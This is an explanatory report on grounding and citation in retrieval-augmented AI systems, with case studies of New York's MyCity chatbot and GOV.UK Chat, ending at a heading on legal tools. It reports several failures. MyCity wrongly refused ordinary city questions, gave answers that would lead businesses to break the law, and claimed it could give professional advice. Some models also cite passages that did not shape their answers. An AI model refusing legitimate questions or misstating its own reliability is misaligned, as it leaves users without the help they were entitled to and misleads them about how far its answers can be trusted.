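# Retrieval-grounded generation and citation as safety controls in AI deployments

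## What grounding and citation are, and which errors they control

A large language model can answer many questions from what it learned in training, but its answers include no record of where each statement came from, and some of the statements are false. Organisations that offer these models to the public or their own staff therefore often make them answer from a chosen set of documents, a practice called grounding. They usually do this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection for each question and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Most of these systems also cite the passages so that readers can check the source of a statement. As a safety control, grounding with citation should make errors rarer and the remaining ones easier to catch.

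*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the basic design, which connects a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. People can inspect and replace an index far more easily than a model's weights. When human raters compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, they judged the retrieval model's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain model's in 7.1%. OpenAI's WebGPT and Google's LaMDA soon added citations to web pages. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports each answer with a verbatim quotation and can decline the questions on which its confidence is lowest.

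### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a company's chat assistant uses the staff handbook to answer questions, and an employee asks how much notice she must give before parental leave. The handbook requires eight weeks, but two paragraphs later it makes an exception for adoptions, which require only two weeks.

The work starts long before she types anything. Someone decides which documents the system may answer from (the approved corpus) and removes drafts, duplicates and last year's handbook. Software then converts the files to plain text, which can introduce many errors. *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents* (Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for questions about climate laws and policies. Its documents averaged 80 pages, several ran past 1,000, and readers often needed the tables, figures and layout to understand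 them. If the handbook lists its notice periods in a table and the conversion scrambles it, no later stage can repair it.

Next the software splits the text into passages, or "chunks". Lewis and colleagues used blocks of 100 words, which gave them 21 million passages. A split can separate a rule from the words that identify its subject. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a pipeline modelled on industrial ones and sorted its errors into 16 types. One of their test questions was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it low and missed it. A common remedy is to add a little context to each passage before indexing it. The AI company Anthropic reports that this cut by 35% the rate at which searches left the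 right passages out of the top 20.

When a user asks a question, the system searches for relevant passages. Keyword search finds passages that share words with the question. Embedding search turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and finds the passages whose numbers are close to the question's, so "time off for a new baby" can find "parental leave". Many systems combine the two, then use another model to rerank the results and pass on only the top few. Reranking can drop a relevant passage that the search found. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, a user asked which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The reranker discarded the passage with one defendant's eight-year sentence, and the answering model named the other defendant, who had received four years.

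The system pastes the remaining passages into a prompt with the question and instructions such as "Answer only from the passages." The model then writes, "You must give eight weeks' notice [1]."

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe different ways of producing citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Some systems let the model answer first and then search for a supporting document. Others show the model retrieved passages, let it write, and run a separate search for citations at the end. In both designs, the citation cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer. If the model writes the answer and citation together, the citation may reflect that process, but this is not guaranteed. Developers can guarantee that a citation points to something real. Menick and colleagues restricted GopherCite's output so that a quotation could contain only exact text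 from the retrieved document. Anthropic likewise promises in its *Citations* documentation that citations will contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, which it splits into sentences for the model to cite. Such designs rule out invented references, but the cited text may still not support the claim.

Some systems check the draft before anyone sees it. Juhasz and colleagues built a prototype that screens incoming questions for malicious intent, scores every answer with automatic judges (models that score another model's output) and shows the user the results. Finally, a system can abstain, either declining to answer or answering only in part, because the documents do not contain the answer.

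### Four properties of one answer

Wallat and colleagues give an example of a correct answer with a citation that does not support it. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns two passages. Passage 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and passage 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model produces "Berlin" from its training, finds that word in passage 2, and replies "Berlin [2]".

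The answer is correct because it is true, regardless of what the documents contain. It is also grounded, because passage 1 is among the supplied documents and supports it. It lacks citation support because the passage it cites doesn't mention capitals, and it lacks citation faithfulness because passage 2 did not influence the answer. (Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness, which makes the literature confusing.) Small changes to the case give other combinations. In the last row of the table, passage 1 comes from an old West German text and names Bonn.

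| Answer | How it arose | Correctness | Groundedness | Citation support | Citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin [1] | The model used passage 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin [1] | The model recalled the answer and found a passage to match | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Berlin [2] | The model recalled the answer and matched on the word "Berlin" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bonn [1] | The model used an outdated passage 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

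A reader cannot tell the first two rows apart because their text is identical. The difference hardly matters for checking this one answer, but it matters for the next, because a model that answers from memory instead of the document will also do so when its memory is out of date or the handbook departs from common practice. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that whether it cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Wallat and colleagues treat support as a requirement for faithfulness, but keeping the two separate is useful because a passage can influence an answer without supporting it.

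Cases like the Bonn row occur in practice. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Part of the problem is that GopherCite has to support its answers with quotations, and few people publish pages saying that Red Bull doesn't give you wings, so a truthful answer has little to quote.

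### Preventing errors and detecting them

Juhasz and colleagues separate techniques that prevent false statements from techniques that detect them, and recommend combining several because none works every time. Grounding is a prevention technique. It gives the model the text it needs, so the model has less need to guess.

Grounding can greatly reduce wrong answers. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions to three commercial RAG products and to a model without retrieval. The model without retrieval got about 56% wrong, while the products got between 2% and 3% wrong. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products, though they published their logs and their own product did not come first. The conditions were favourable because the team had collected one document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents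 contained the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft, and average accuracy rose from 24.3% to 68.5% with retrieval from the game's wiki. In Leung and colleagues' pipeline, which answered English questions about finance, law and medicine, 27% of the answers were still wrong. A low error rate on one corpus is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

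Citation makes errors easier to detect but leaves them in the answer. The reader can compare a sentence with a passage instead of researching the matter from scratch, which is why Menick and colleagues chose short quotations over links to whole pages. Citation helps only if someone makes the comparison. The presence of a citation is almost useless as a sign of quality. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, excluding questions that the documents could not answer, 98% of the CustomGPT.ai product's wrong answers cited sources, and every wrong answer from the Gemini product had retrieved passages attached.

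### What the control reaches and what it misses

Grounding most clearly reduces invented facts. Leung and colleagues' automatic classifier attributed only 34 of 832 errors to fabricated content, compared with 229 to searches that missed the relevant passage, 207 to context broken by splitting, and 178 to misread sources. These counts are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators on the type of error only 40.3% of the time. But the annotators attributed errors to retrieval even more often than the classifier did, so the disagreement gives no reason to think that fabrication was the larger problem.

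Grounding can also reduce errors from outdated knowledge. When the company changes its notice period, it replaces a page of the handbook, and the next answer can reflect the change without retraining. But the corpus can also become outdated. Thakur and colleagues froze their copy of the wiki at 31 March 2025 and asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The wiki did not document that item until July, so the correct reply was that the question could not be answered from the sources. Qwen3 32B instead replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points, when it actually provides 4.

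That case also belongs to a wider group, questions outside the scope of the documents. The control then depends on the product declining to answer, and products differ enormously in how often they do. In tests by do Rosario and colleagues, 18 questions had answers that were missing from the corpus. Over three rounds, the CustomGPT.ai product answered 16.7% of them anyway, OpenAI's 22.2% and Google's 98.1%. More than half of Google's answers to these questions were true, so ordinary accuracy scores obscure its failure to abstain. A model's memory would be much less useful for questions about a private corpus, such as a staff handbook.

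In Thakur and colleagues' study, models responded that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search. Allowing up to two more searches lowered this to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, had found that retrieval made older models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. These percentages include questions that the passages could answer, so some of that drop was appropriate. Both studies support the broader point that models often answer even when a passage is on topic but does not settle the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle whether Ali lives in France or in Texas.

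Grounding and citation do not control errors in the source documents. If last year's handbook is still in the corpus, the employee may receive an answer that is grounded, properly cited and wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on a version of this problem. It replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible false one, then mixed the passage with four others that held no answer. Instructions to abstain when the context was misleading did not solve the problem. They probably could not have done so reliably, because no second source contradicted the false passage. A model could doubt it only by trusting its own memory, which a grounded model is instructed not to do. When documents contradict each other, a model has evidence that one of them may be wrong. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in every such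 task, while many other models relied on a single source.

A missing exception is harder to notice. Suppose the employee is adopting. She reads "eight weeks' notice [1]", opens the passage, and finds exactly that. The two-week rule is in a passage that the search did not return, and nothing on her screen suggests that it exists. Checking a citation does not show what the answer leaves out. Menick and colleagues raise the same worry about cherry-picked evidence, such as a quoted study that convinces a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it.

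A model can also reason badly from a good source. One answer in Leung and colleagues' collection said a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million instead of $30 million, because the model had added two figures that did not belong together. Another placed December before October. Better retrieval does little to prevent these misreadings. When the team improved how it split documents and passed more passages to the model, total errors fell from 832 to 534, but misreadings fell only from 178 to 164. A citation can expose such a mistake if the reader redoes the reasoning, which takes longer than finding a matching sentence.

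### How small failures compound

Suppose splitting, searching and writing each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently. All three succeed in about 86% of cases (0.95³), so roughly one question in seven is affected by at least one failure. With six such stages, the overall success rate falls to about 74%. Raising it to 94% would require each stage to succeed 99% of the time.

Real stages are not independent. Leung and colleagues stress that early errors cause later ones, as when a bad split leads to a failed search. Multiplying the percentages still works if each one counts only the cases in which every earlier stage succeeded. A stage can also fail without making the answer wrong. Joren and colleagues found that models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages did not contain enough information, partly from memory and partly by luck. Those answers are correct but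 not grounded, so an operator who measures only correctness will overrate the pipeline.

In Thakur and colleagues' study, the search included the target passage among its five results for 91.0% of answerable questions, yet the models' average accuracy was 68.5%. Even if every right answer had depended on that passage, the models answered correctly after only about three-quarters of successful searches.

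The share of answers with undetected errors is the error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors the reader misses. If 14% of answers are wrong and the reader catches half of the errors, she misses errors in 7% of answers. If she opens the source one time in ten, and always recognises a mistake when she does, she misses errors in nearly 13% of answers.

### What makes a use risky

Whether 7% is tolerable depends on how severe the possible harm is and whether anyone can undo it. The employee can correct a wrong notice date with an email, but nobody can take back a wrong dose of medicine. It also depends on how much time the user has to check, since a person who must act within a minute will act on the answer as it stands. The user's expertise matters too. Van Dort and Heuss point out that the promise of verification matters most to people who rely on AI for information and lack the training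 to judge the documents behind it. A citation may make these people more confident in an answer without helping them check it.

These factors affect how readily a system should abstain. In the scoring rule used by Do Rosario and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). A system should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds 80% if *k* is 4, or 90% if *k* is 9. The choice of *k* changed how the three products ranked. Google's, which almost never declined to answer, came second when *k* was 1 and last when *k* was 9.

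Abstention can improve the answers a system does give, but a system that declines too often sends people elsewhere for answers it could have given. GopherCite's share of good answers on one set of questions rose from 80% to 90% when it declined the third it was least sure of. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4, which was reliable on contradictory documents, declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues suggest leaving the threshold adjustable, strict for medicine and loose for creative work. The threshold for a staff handbook falls somewhere between, and should probably be stricter for questions about dismissal than for questions about parking.

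## Government chatbots limited to official pages: MyCity and GOV.UK Chat

Governments already publish their rules on their own websites, so a public chatbot needs no new collection of documents. Officials maintain these pages, and few people dispute their authority. New York City and the British government each built a chatbot on such pages. New York's MyCity chatbot ran from October 2023 to February 2026 and became known for answers that would have led businesses to break the law. Britain's GOV.UK Chat opened to users of the government's mobile app in spring 2026 after two pilots, and its developers put its accuracy at 90%.

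### What MyCity answered

The New York chatbot was part of MyCity, a portal through which the city hoped to offer all its services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. The city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including how to comply with regulations and avoid fines.

*Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, a March 2024 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, found that the MyCity chatbot gave reporters wrong answers to questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. It said landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although city law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. It said restaurants could refuse cash and that no city regulation required businesses to take it, although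 the city council had passed one in 2020. It also said, wrongly, that employers could take workers' tips, that funeral homes could conceal their prices, and that no rules covered telling staff about schedule changes. A housing director at Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, then ran her own tests, and the chatbot told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked.

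The answers also varied. One Markup reporter got the right answer on vouchers, but when ten colleagues asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. The news site Quartz repeated two of the questions, getting a correct answer on vouchers and a wrong one on tips. These tests don't establish an error rate, because the reporters did not publish how many questions they asked and they chose subjects where a mistake would matter. But the chatbot got basic points of law wrong, and several people reproduced the errors independently. Limiting it to official pages had not stopped it from stating the opposite of the rules.

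### The tips answer, step by step

Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) quotes the chatbot's full answer about tips. The answer began with "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips", described two rules from the city's information on payroll and tip reporting, drew a conclusion from them, and linked to the page.

| Statement in the answer | Correct? | Does the cited page support it? |
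|---|---|---|
| An employer can take a cut of workers' tips | No | No |
| Employers must report the tips that employees report to them | Yes | Apparently |
| Employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report all of them to the employer | Yes | Apparently |
| "Therefore" the employer may take a portion | No | No |

The "therefore" is wrong because an employee who reports tips is only telling the employer how much she received, which doesn't determine who keeps the money. Under the New York State Senate's text of *Section 196-D* of the Labor Law, no employer may "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" that an employee receives. The same section does not rule out a separate practice, the tip credit, in which an employer counts tips towards the minimum wage. In 2026, according to NYC Business's *Minimum Wage* page, a restaurant could pay tipped food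 workers $11.35 an hour in cash and count $5.65 in tips towards the $17 minimum. A good answer would have begun with "no" and then explained the credit, since an owner who has heard of it could easily mistake it for permission to take a share of the tips.

Half of the statements in the table are sound, so an evaluator who counted supported statements would score the answer at 50%, even though it was useless to the person who asked. The citation was probably faithful in the narrow sense, because the reporting page evidently shaped the answer, but it did not support the claim that mattered. A reader who followed the link would have found a real city page that seemed to cover the right subject. She would have caught the error only if she noticed that the page never mentioned employers keeping tips, and an omission like that is harder to spot than a contradiction.

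It is unclear whether the search missed a page on the prohibition or the corpus never contained one. A gap in the corpus is plausible because the law on tips is state law, and the city's current minimum wage page sends businesses to the state's Department of Labor for the wage rules, although the 2024 pages may have been different. In either case, the system should have abstained because the passage it had on the topic did not settle the question.

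Missing state law cannot explain the answers on vouchers and cash, because those are city rules. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes the chatbot saying that a restaurant could serve cheese nibbled by a rodent, and recommending that it assess the damage and inform customers. That answer also seems unlikely to have come from an official page. A Microsoft spokesperson told Offenhartz that the company was working with the city to make the outputs accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation", which suggests that some were not.

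### From wrong answers to wrong refusals

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that, weeks before the investigation, the commissioner of the city's Department of Small Business Services had discussed an Air Canada chatbot that misstated the airline's refund rules. "That can't happen to government," he said. After the city's own chatbot gave wrong answers, Mayor Eric Adams kept it online and promised to fix it. The original page had carried a small note that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city then labelled it a beta product, told users to double-check answers through the links provided, and warned them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice.

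Neither instruction was easy to follow. The Markup's reporters had found that many answers came without links. Whether a business owner may refuse cash is a legal question, and the city had promoted the service for questions of that kind. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether she could use it for professional business advice, it contradicted the warning and answered yes, presumably because none of its documents described its limits.

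In October 2024 a council member asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which ran the chatbot, whether the chatbot's answers had become accurate. An OTI official replied that upgrades, including newer models, had reduced errors and disclosures of information the chatbot should have withheld. He had no figures and could not describe any testing before the launch, though he was speaking for another team (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

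By 2025 the recorded failures had changed, and nearly every example in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) is a refusal to answer. The report, published that December, covers the chatbot as part of a project that had cost over $100 million. The city had by then added content from 311, its general information service. The chatbot refused questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics", although all three are city government topics. When the Office of Technology and Innovation reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it listed 23 about government services that had gone unanswered, including who the mayor was.

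The refusals were also inconsistent. The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line and got a refusal, then asked again and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, while one about a "5 year old kid" succeeded. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors pointed out that this would be hardest on people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

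OTI claimed more than 95% accuracy and almost no hallucinations, which it defined as false or fabricated responses, including answers from outside the approved content. The auditors objected that OTI had divided by the prompts it recorded instead of the questions people asked. When divided by questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. OTI had also left out answers that it classed as having "room for improvement". Its report for that month listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had found some by repeating a question.

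The auditors and OTI also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction. OTI put negative feedback at about 2.25%, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200, a calculation that treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors were right to reject that method. But 70 voluntary ratings are a poor sample, and people with a complaint may be more likely to leave one, so the 71% figure isn't a reliable estimate for all users either.

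OTI rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one for structured testing of the chatbot. OTI said it already did such testing and supplied a one-page summary from 2023, which the auditors judged too thin to assess. About a month later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that cutting the chatbot could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and estimating that it cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down. The Markup also reported that the city had improved some answers since 2024 but seemed to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, which is consistent with its refusals during the audit. The city seems to have replaced some dangerous answers with useless ones, which made the chatbot safer but left business owners with little reason to use it.

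### How GOV.UK Chat builds an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, shortly before MyCity's launch. GDS describes the current design in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A real question illustrates what each layer does. A user writes that her pension is £33,000 and asks whether she has to give back her "heating payment". She means the winter fuel payment, which the state recovers from pensioners with incomes above £35,000.

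GDS restricts the approved corpus to guidance published on GOV.UK. It then uses metadata, the labels that describe each page, to favour authoritative and current pages and exclude any with personal information.

The software next splits each page into chunks at the page's headings instead of after a fixed number of words, and each chunk keeps the headings above it. A paragraph that begins "You will have to repay it if..." makes sense only with headings such as "Winter Fuel Payment" and "If your income is over £35,000" (invented here for illustration).

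A router first classifies what the user wants, using a language model to choose from a fixed set of strategies for greetings, requests for advice, genuine questions about government and other types of message. GOV.UK Chat does not give advice, so it directs users who ask for it to guidance. The heating question is close to a request for advice because the user wants a ruling on her own case. A separate check, the pre-generation guardrail, blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes an answer.

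The system then searches by meaning, using an embedding model from Amazon. The user wrote "heating payment", and the answer referred to the winter fuel payment despite the different wording. But similarity in meaning is a weak guide to authority, since an old announcement about winter fuel payments may match the question as well as the current guidance does. GDS therefore re-ranks the results using weights that favour current and relevant document types. It chose these weights after reviewing every type of document on GOV.UK.

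The remaining passages go to the model as JSON, a format with labelled fields. Each passage includes its text, its parent headings and a description of its source page, and the structure marks where one source ends and the next begins. GDS reports that this structure, together with changes to the instructions, significantly improved accuracy and completeness and avoided invented links. GDS publishes no separate figures for these gains.

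If GOV.UK holds only part of an answer, the model gives that part and directs the user to the most closely related guidance. Partial answers fall between MyCity's two failures, which were guessing confidently and refusing to answer at all. Finally, a guardrail checks the draft answer. GDS says this protects against inappropriate output but does not describe checking each claim against its source, so the guardrail may not catch unsupported claims.

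Earlier messages in a conversation also affect how the system interprets a new question. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guidance, recommends clearing the chat before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate. A user who doesn't may get a worse answer from the same documents.

### What "90% accurate" means

GDS judged each version of the system by six criteria and required every change to improve at least one without harming the others. The third column of the table below adds an example of failure on each criterion, mostly from MyCity.

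| Criterion | What GDS requires | A failure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answers strictly follow the retrieved GOV.UK content | The "therefore" in the tips answer |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Refusing a question about trash collection as off-topic |
| Factual accuracy | GOV.UK sources confirm every fact | "You can make your restaurant cash-free" |
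| Factual completeness | The answer has all the necessary details | A correct answer on vouchers that leaves out the exception for small buildings (hypothetical) |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | A refusal that becomes an answer on the second try |
| Reputational safety | The system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate output | The rat-bitten cheese |

The list is better than a single score because completeness is a separate requirement. But even "factual accuracy" means agreement with GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an error on a government page would pass.

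Two public pilots supplied the evidence for release. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web version, and 641 people later asked 2,670 in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automatic judges rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The remaining 10% therefore includes incomplete answers as well as false ones, and GDS does not say how many there were of each.

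The 14-point rise is real progress but shows little about which layer produced it. GDS credits both its own data scientists and better models. The system originally ran on the technology behind ChatGPT, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and moved to Anthropic's Claude. An operator who copied the layers but kept a 2023 model could not expect to reach 90%.

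GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so GDS enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the answers given, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), 9% get an inaccurate one, and 12% get none. Only the inaccurate answers can mislead users, but those who get no answer still have to look elsewhere.

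MyCity scored higher than GOV.UK Chat in their operators' own figures, "over 95%" against 90%, but the audit makes that ranking hard to believe. OTI left doubtful answers out of its count, while GDS counted incomplete ones as failures. An operator's percentage means little unless the reader knows what it counts as a success and which questions it leaves out. GDS also reports that 73% of the app users it surveyed found the service useful and 64% were satisfied, but these figures need care too because its account of the methods lists only 45 responses.

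An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. GDS accepts this because the more powerful models are slower and it ranks accuracy above speed. In tests, people liked seeing the answer appear as the model wrote it, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails before offering this, because they check the finished answer and users would already have read part of it by then.

GDS released the service quietly in the app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot. At the pilot's rates, at most about 1,300 answers would have fallen below the standard in those seven weeks, even if every question had been in scope. People asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, where an incomplete answer can cost them money.

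### The exception that goes missing

The heating question comes from an outside test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG). *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes how LITRG put common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026. Some answers were good. When LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the threshold of £10,000 in savings income, added that other circumstances might still require a return, and explained how the state collects the tax when no return is required.

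The answer to the pensioner began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is true if the pension is her only income, but the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, and she had mentioned only her pension. If she also had the £5,000 of interest from the other question, her total would be £38,000 and she would have to repay. Further down, the answer did include advice to check whether her income was over the threshold and a link to the right guidance. LITRG reasonably worried that many people would stop reading after the first line.

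Here the system had the rule and linked to it, but applied it badly. It treated one figure as the user's whole income and expressed doubt only after giving its conclusion. A better reply would have been, "Do you have any other income?" GDS had built a way to ask such questions, but it was meant for ambiguous wording. The user's question was clear but left out a fact she did not know she needed to give.

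The answer on capital gains tax was worse. LITRG asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe the tax, and the chatbot said they would not. British tax law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value. If someone bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000, they have a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes, even though they received no money. Reliefs may reduce or remove the tax, so the chatbot's answer will be right for some people, but it did not mention the rule. Someone who relied on it might give away the house before learning that they owed tax.

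LITRG does not report which pages this answer linked to, so the search may have missed the passage on gifts, or the model may have misread the text it was given. The result for the user is the same either way, and checking a citation would not reveal the omission, just as it would not have revealed the missing adoption rule in the staff handbook. Counting supported statements would miss it too. An answer with four statements, all supported by the documents, scores 100% even if it leaves out an exception that would have reversed the advice. Only a test for completeness can catch the omission, and the assessor must already know the exception.

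Omissions of this kind are hard to prevent because tax and benefit rules have many conditions, and a short conversational answer has to leave most of them out. The system can pick out the one that applies to the user only if it has the right passage and the right facts about her life.

LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below GDS's 90%, but cautioned that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It doesn't report how many questions it asked or what percentage were answered correctly. As a specialist group, it is also likely to have asked about points where it knows people go wrong. Its test shows that serious omissions occur in a live system with all of GDS's layers in place, but not how often. GDS's figure covers all topics together, and it could answer that question by publishing accuracy for tax separately.

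The government's descriptions of the risk differ in tone. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), the press release for the launch, promises "clear, reliable answers instantly". The app reminds new users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, GDS describes a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". One answer in ten below the standard is hard to call small, even if many of those answers are only incomplete. The August post still describes the tool as experimental and does not mention any correction to the tax answers. It also does not announce a release on the GOV.UK website, which GDS had planned in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) and in March had expected to start testing later in 2026.

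### Why the two systems fared differently

Both chatbots drew on official pages, so that restriction cannot explain why New York's was discredited and closed while GOV.UK Chat is still growing. The most likely explanation is preparation. GDS spent 32 months between its first prototype and the soft launch, recruited thousands of people for pilots, had experts read conversations, and changed the design in response. New York opened its chatbot to the public in 2023 and gave auditors only a one-page record of earlier tests. Adams defended finding faults in public as the way technology develops. Any employment or housing lawyer could have suggested The Markup's first questions, and an afternoon with one would probably have exposed the worst answers before launch.

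The age of the models must account for some of the difference, though probably not all. New York upgraded its models in 2024, but a year later its system could still fail on "nyc" in lower case. The fault seems more likely to lie in how the system screened questions than in the model that wrote the answers, but this is a guess because the city never published the design.

The fit between corpus and questions may also have mattered. A New York employer has to obey city, state and federal law, but the chatbot drew on city pages. The ban on taking tips is state law, and the rule on funeral prices is federal. GOV.UK has over 80,000 pages of guidance from across national government, so it covers much more of what its users ask about. The number of pages matters less than whether the corpus contains the rule that decides the question and whether the system can detect when it doesn't. Other American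 cities were more cautious. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models at all. Such a chatbot can answer fewer questions, but it cannot make up its own inferences.

New York and GDS also repaired faults differently. After the investigation, New York worked through the published examples and appears to have narrowed what the chatbot would answer. GDS rules out patches for specific questions because the service covers too many topics, and requires each improvement to work across all of them. This rule should prevent fixes that correct the answers a journalist reported but leave similar questions broken. It also means that an error LITRG found in May could persist until a general change removes it.

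The evidence doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two systems, because nobody put the same questions to both before MyCity went offline. Journalists looked for MyCity's worst answers, and auditors later used legal powers to examine it. Most of what is known about GOV.UK Chat comes from the people who built it. The one detailed outside test covered a single subject and quickly found an answer as misleading as some of MyCity's. MyCity's closure is also weak evidence, because a new mayor with a $12 billion budget gap had reasons to drop his predecessor's project whatever its accuracy. Nobody knows how many people acted on a wrong answer from either system. GDS could settle part of the question by running the same set of questions, including some written by outside specialists, with one layer switched off at a time and publishing the results.

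## Legal research tools built on case-law databases

Lawyers need answers backed by legal authority, which in American law is often a judge's earlier decision. General chatbots became notorious for inventing such decisions, and in 2023 a New York court sanctioned lawyers over a filing that cited fictional cases from ChatGPT. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the market for searchable databases of American law. Starting in October 2023, both companies launched RAG tools that answer questions from those databases.

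Grounding answers in a case-law database is harder than grounding them in government web pages, because a tool can report an authentic decision accurately and still get the law wrong. A city can delete an outdated page, but a law library has to keep decisions that later courts overruled. Decisions also contain a good deal of text that isn't law, such as the losing side's arguments and lower-court rulings that the judges go on to reverse.

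### Promises of "hallucination-free" citations

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said RAG cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) collected these statements and found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them.

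The companies also used "hallucination" in different senses. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that its links opened real documents. It did not cover whether the answers were correct or whether the documents supported them. By that standard, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

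### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

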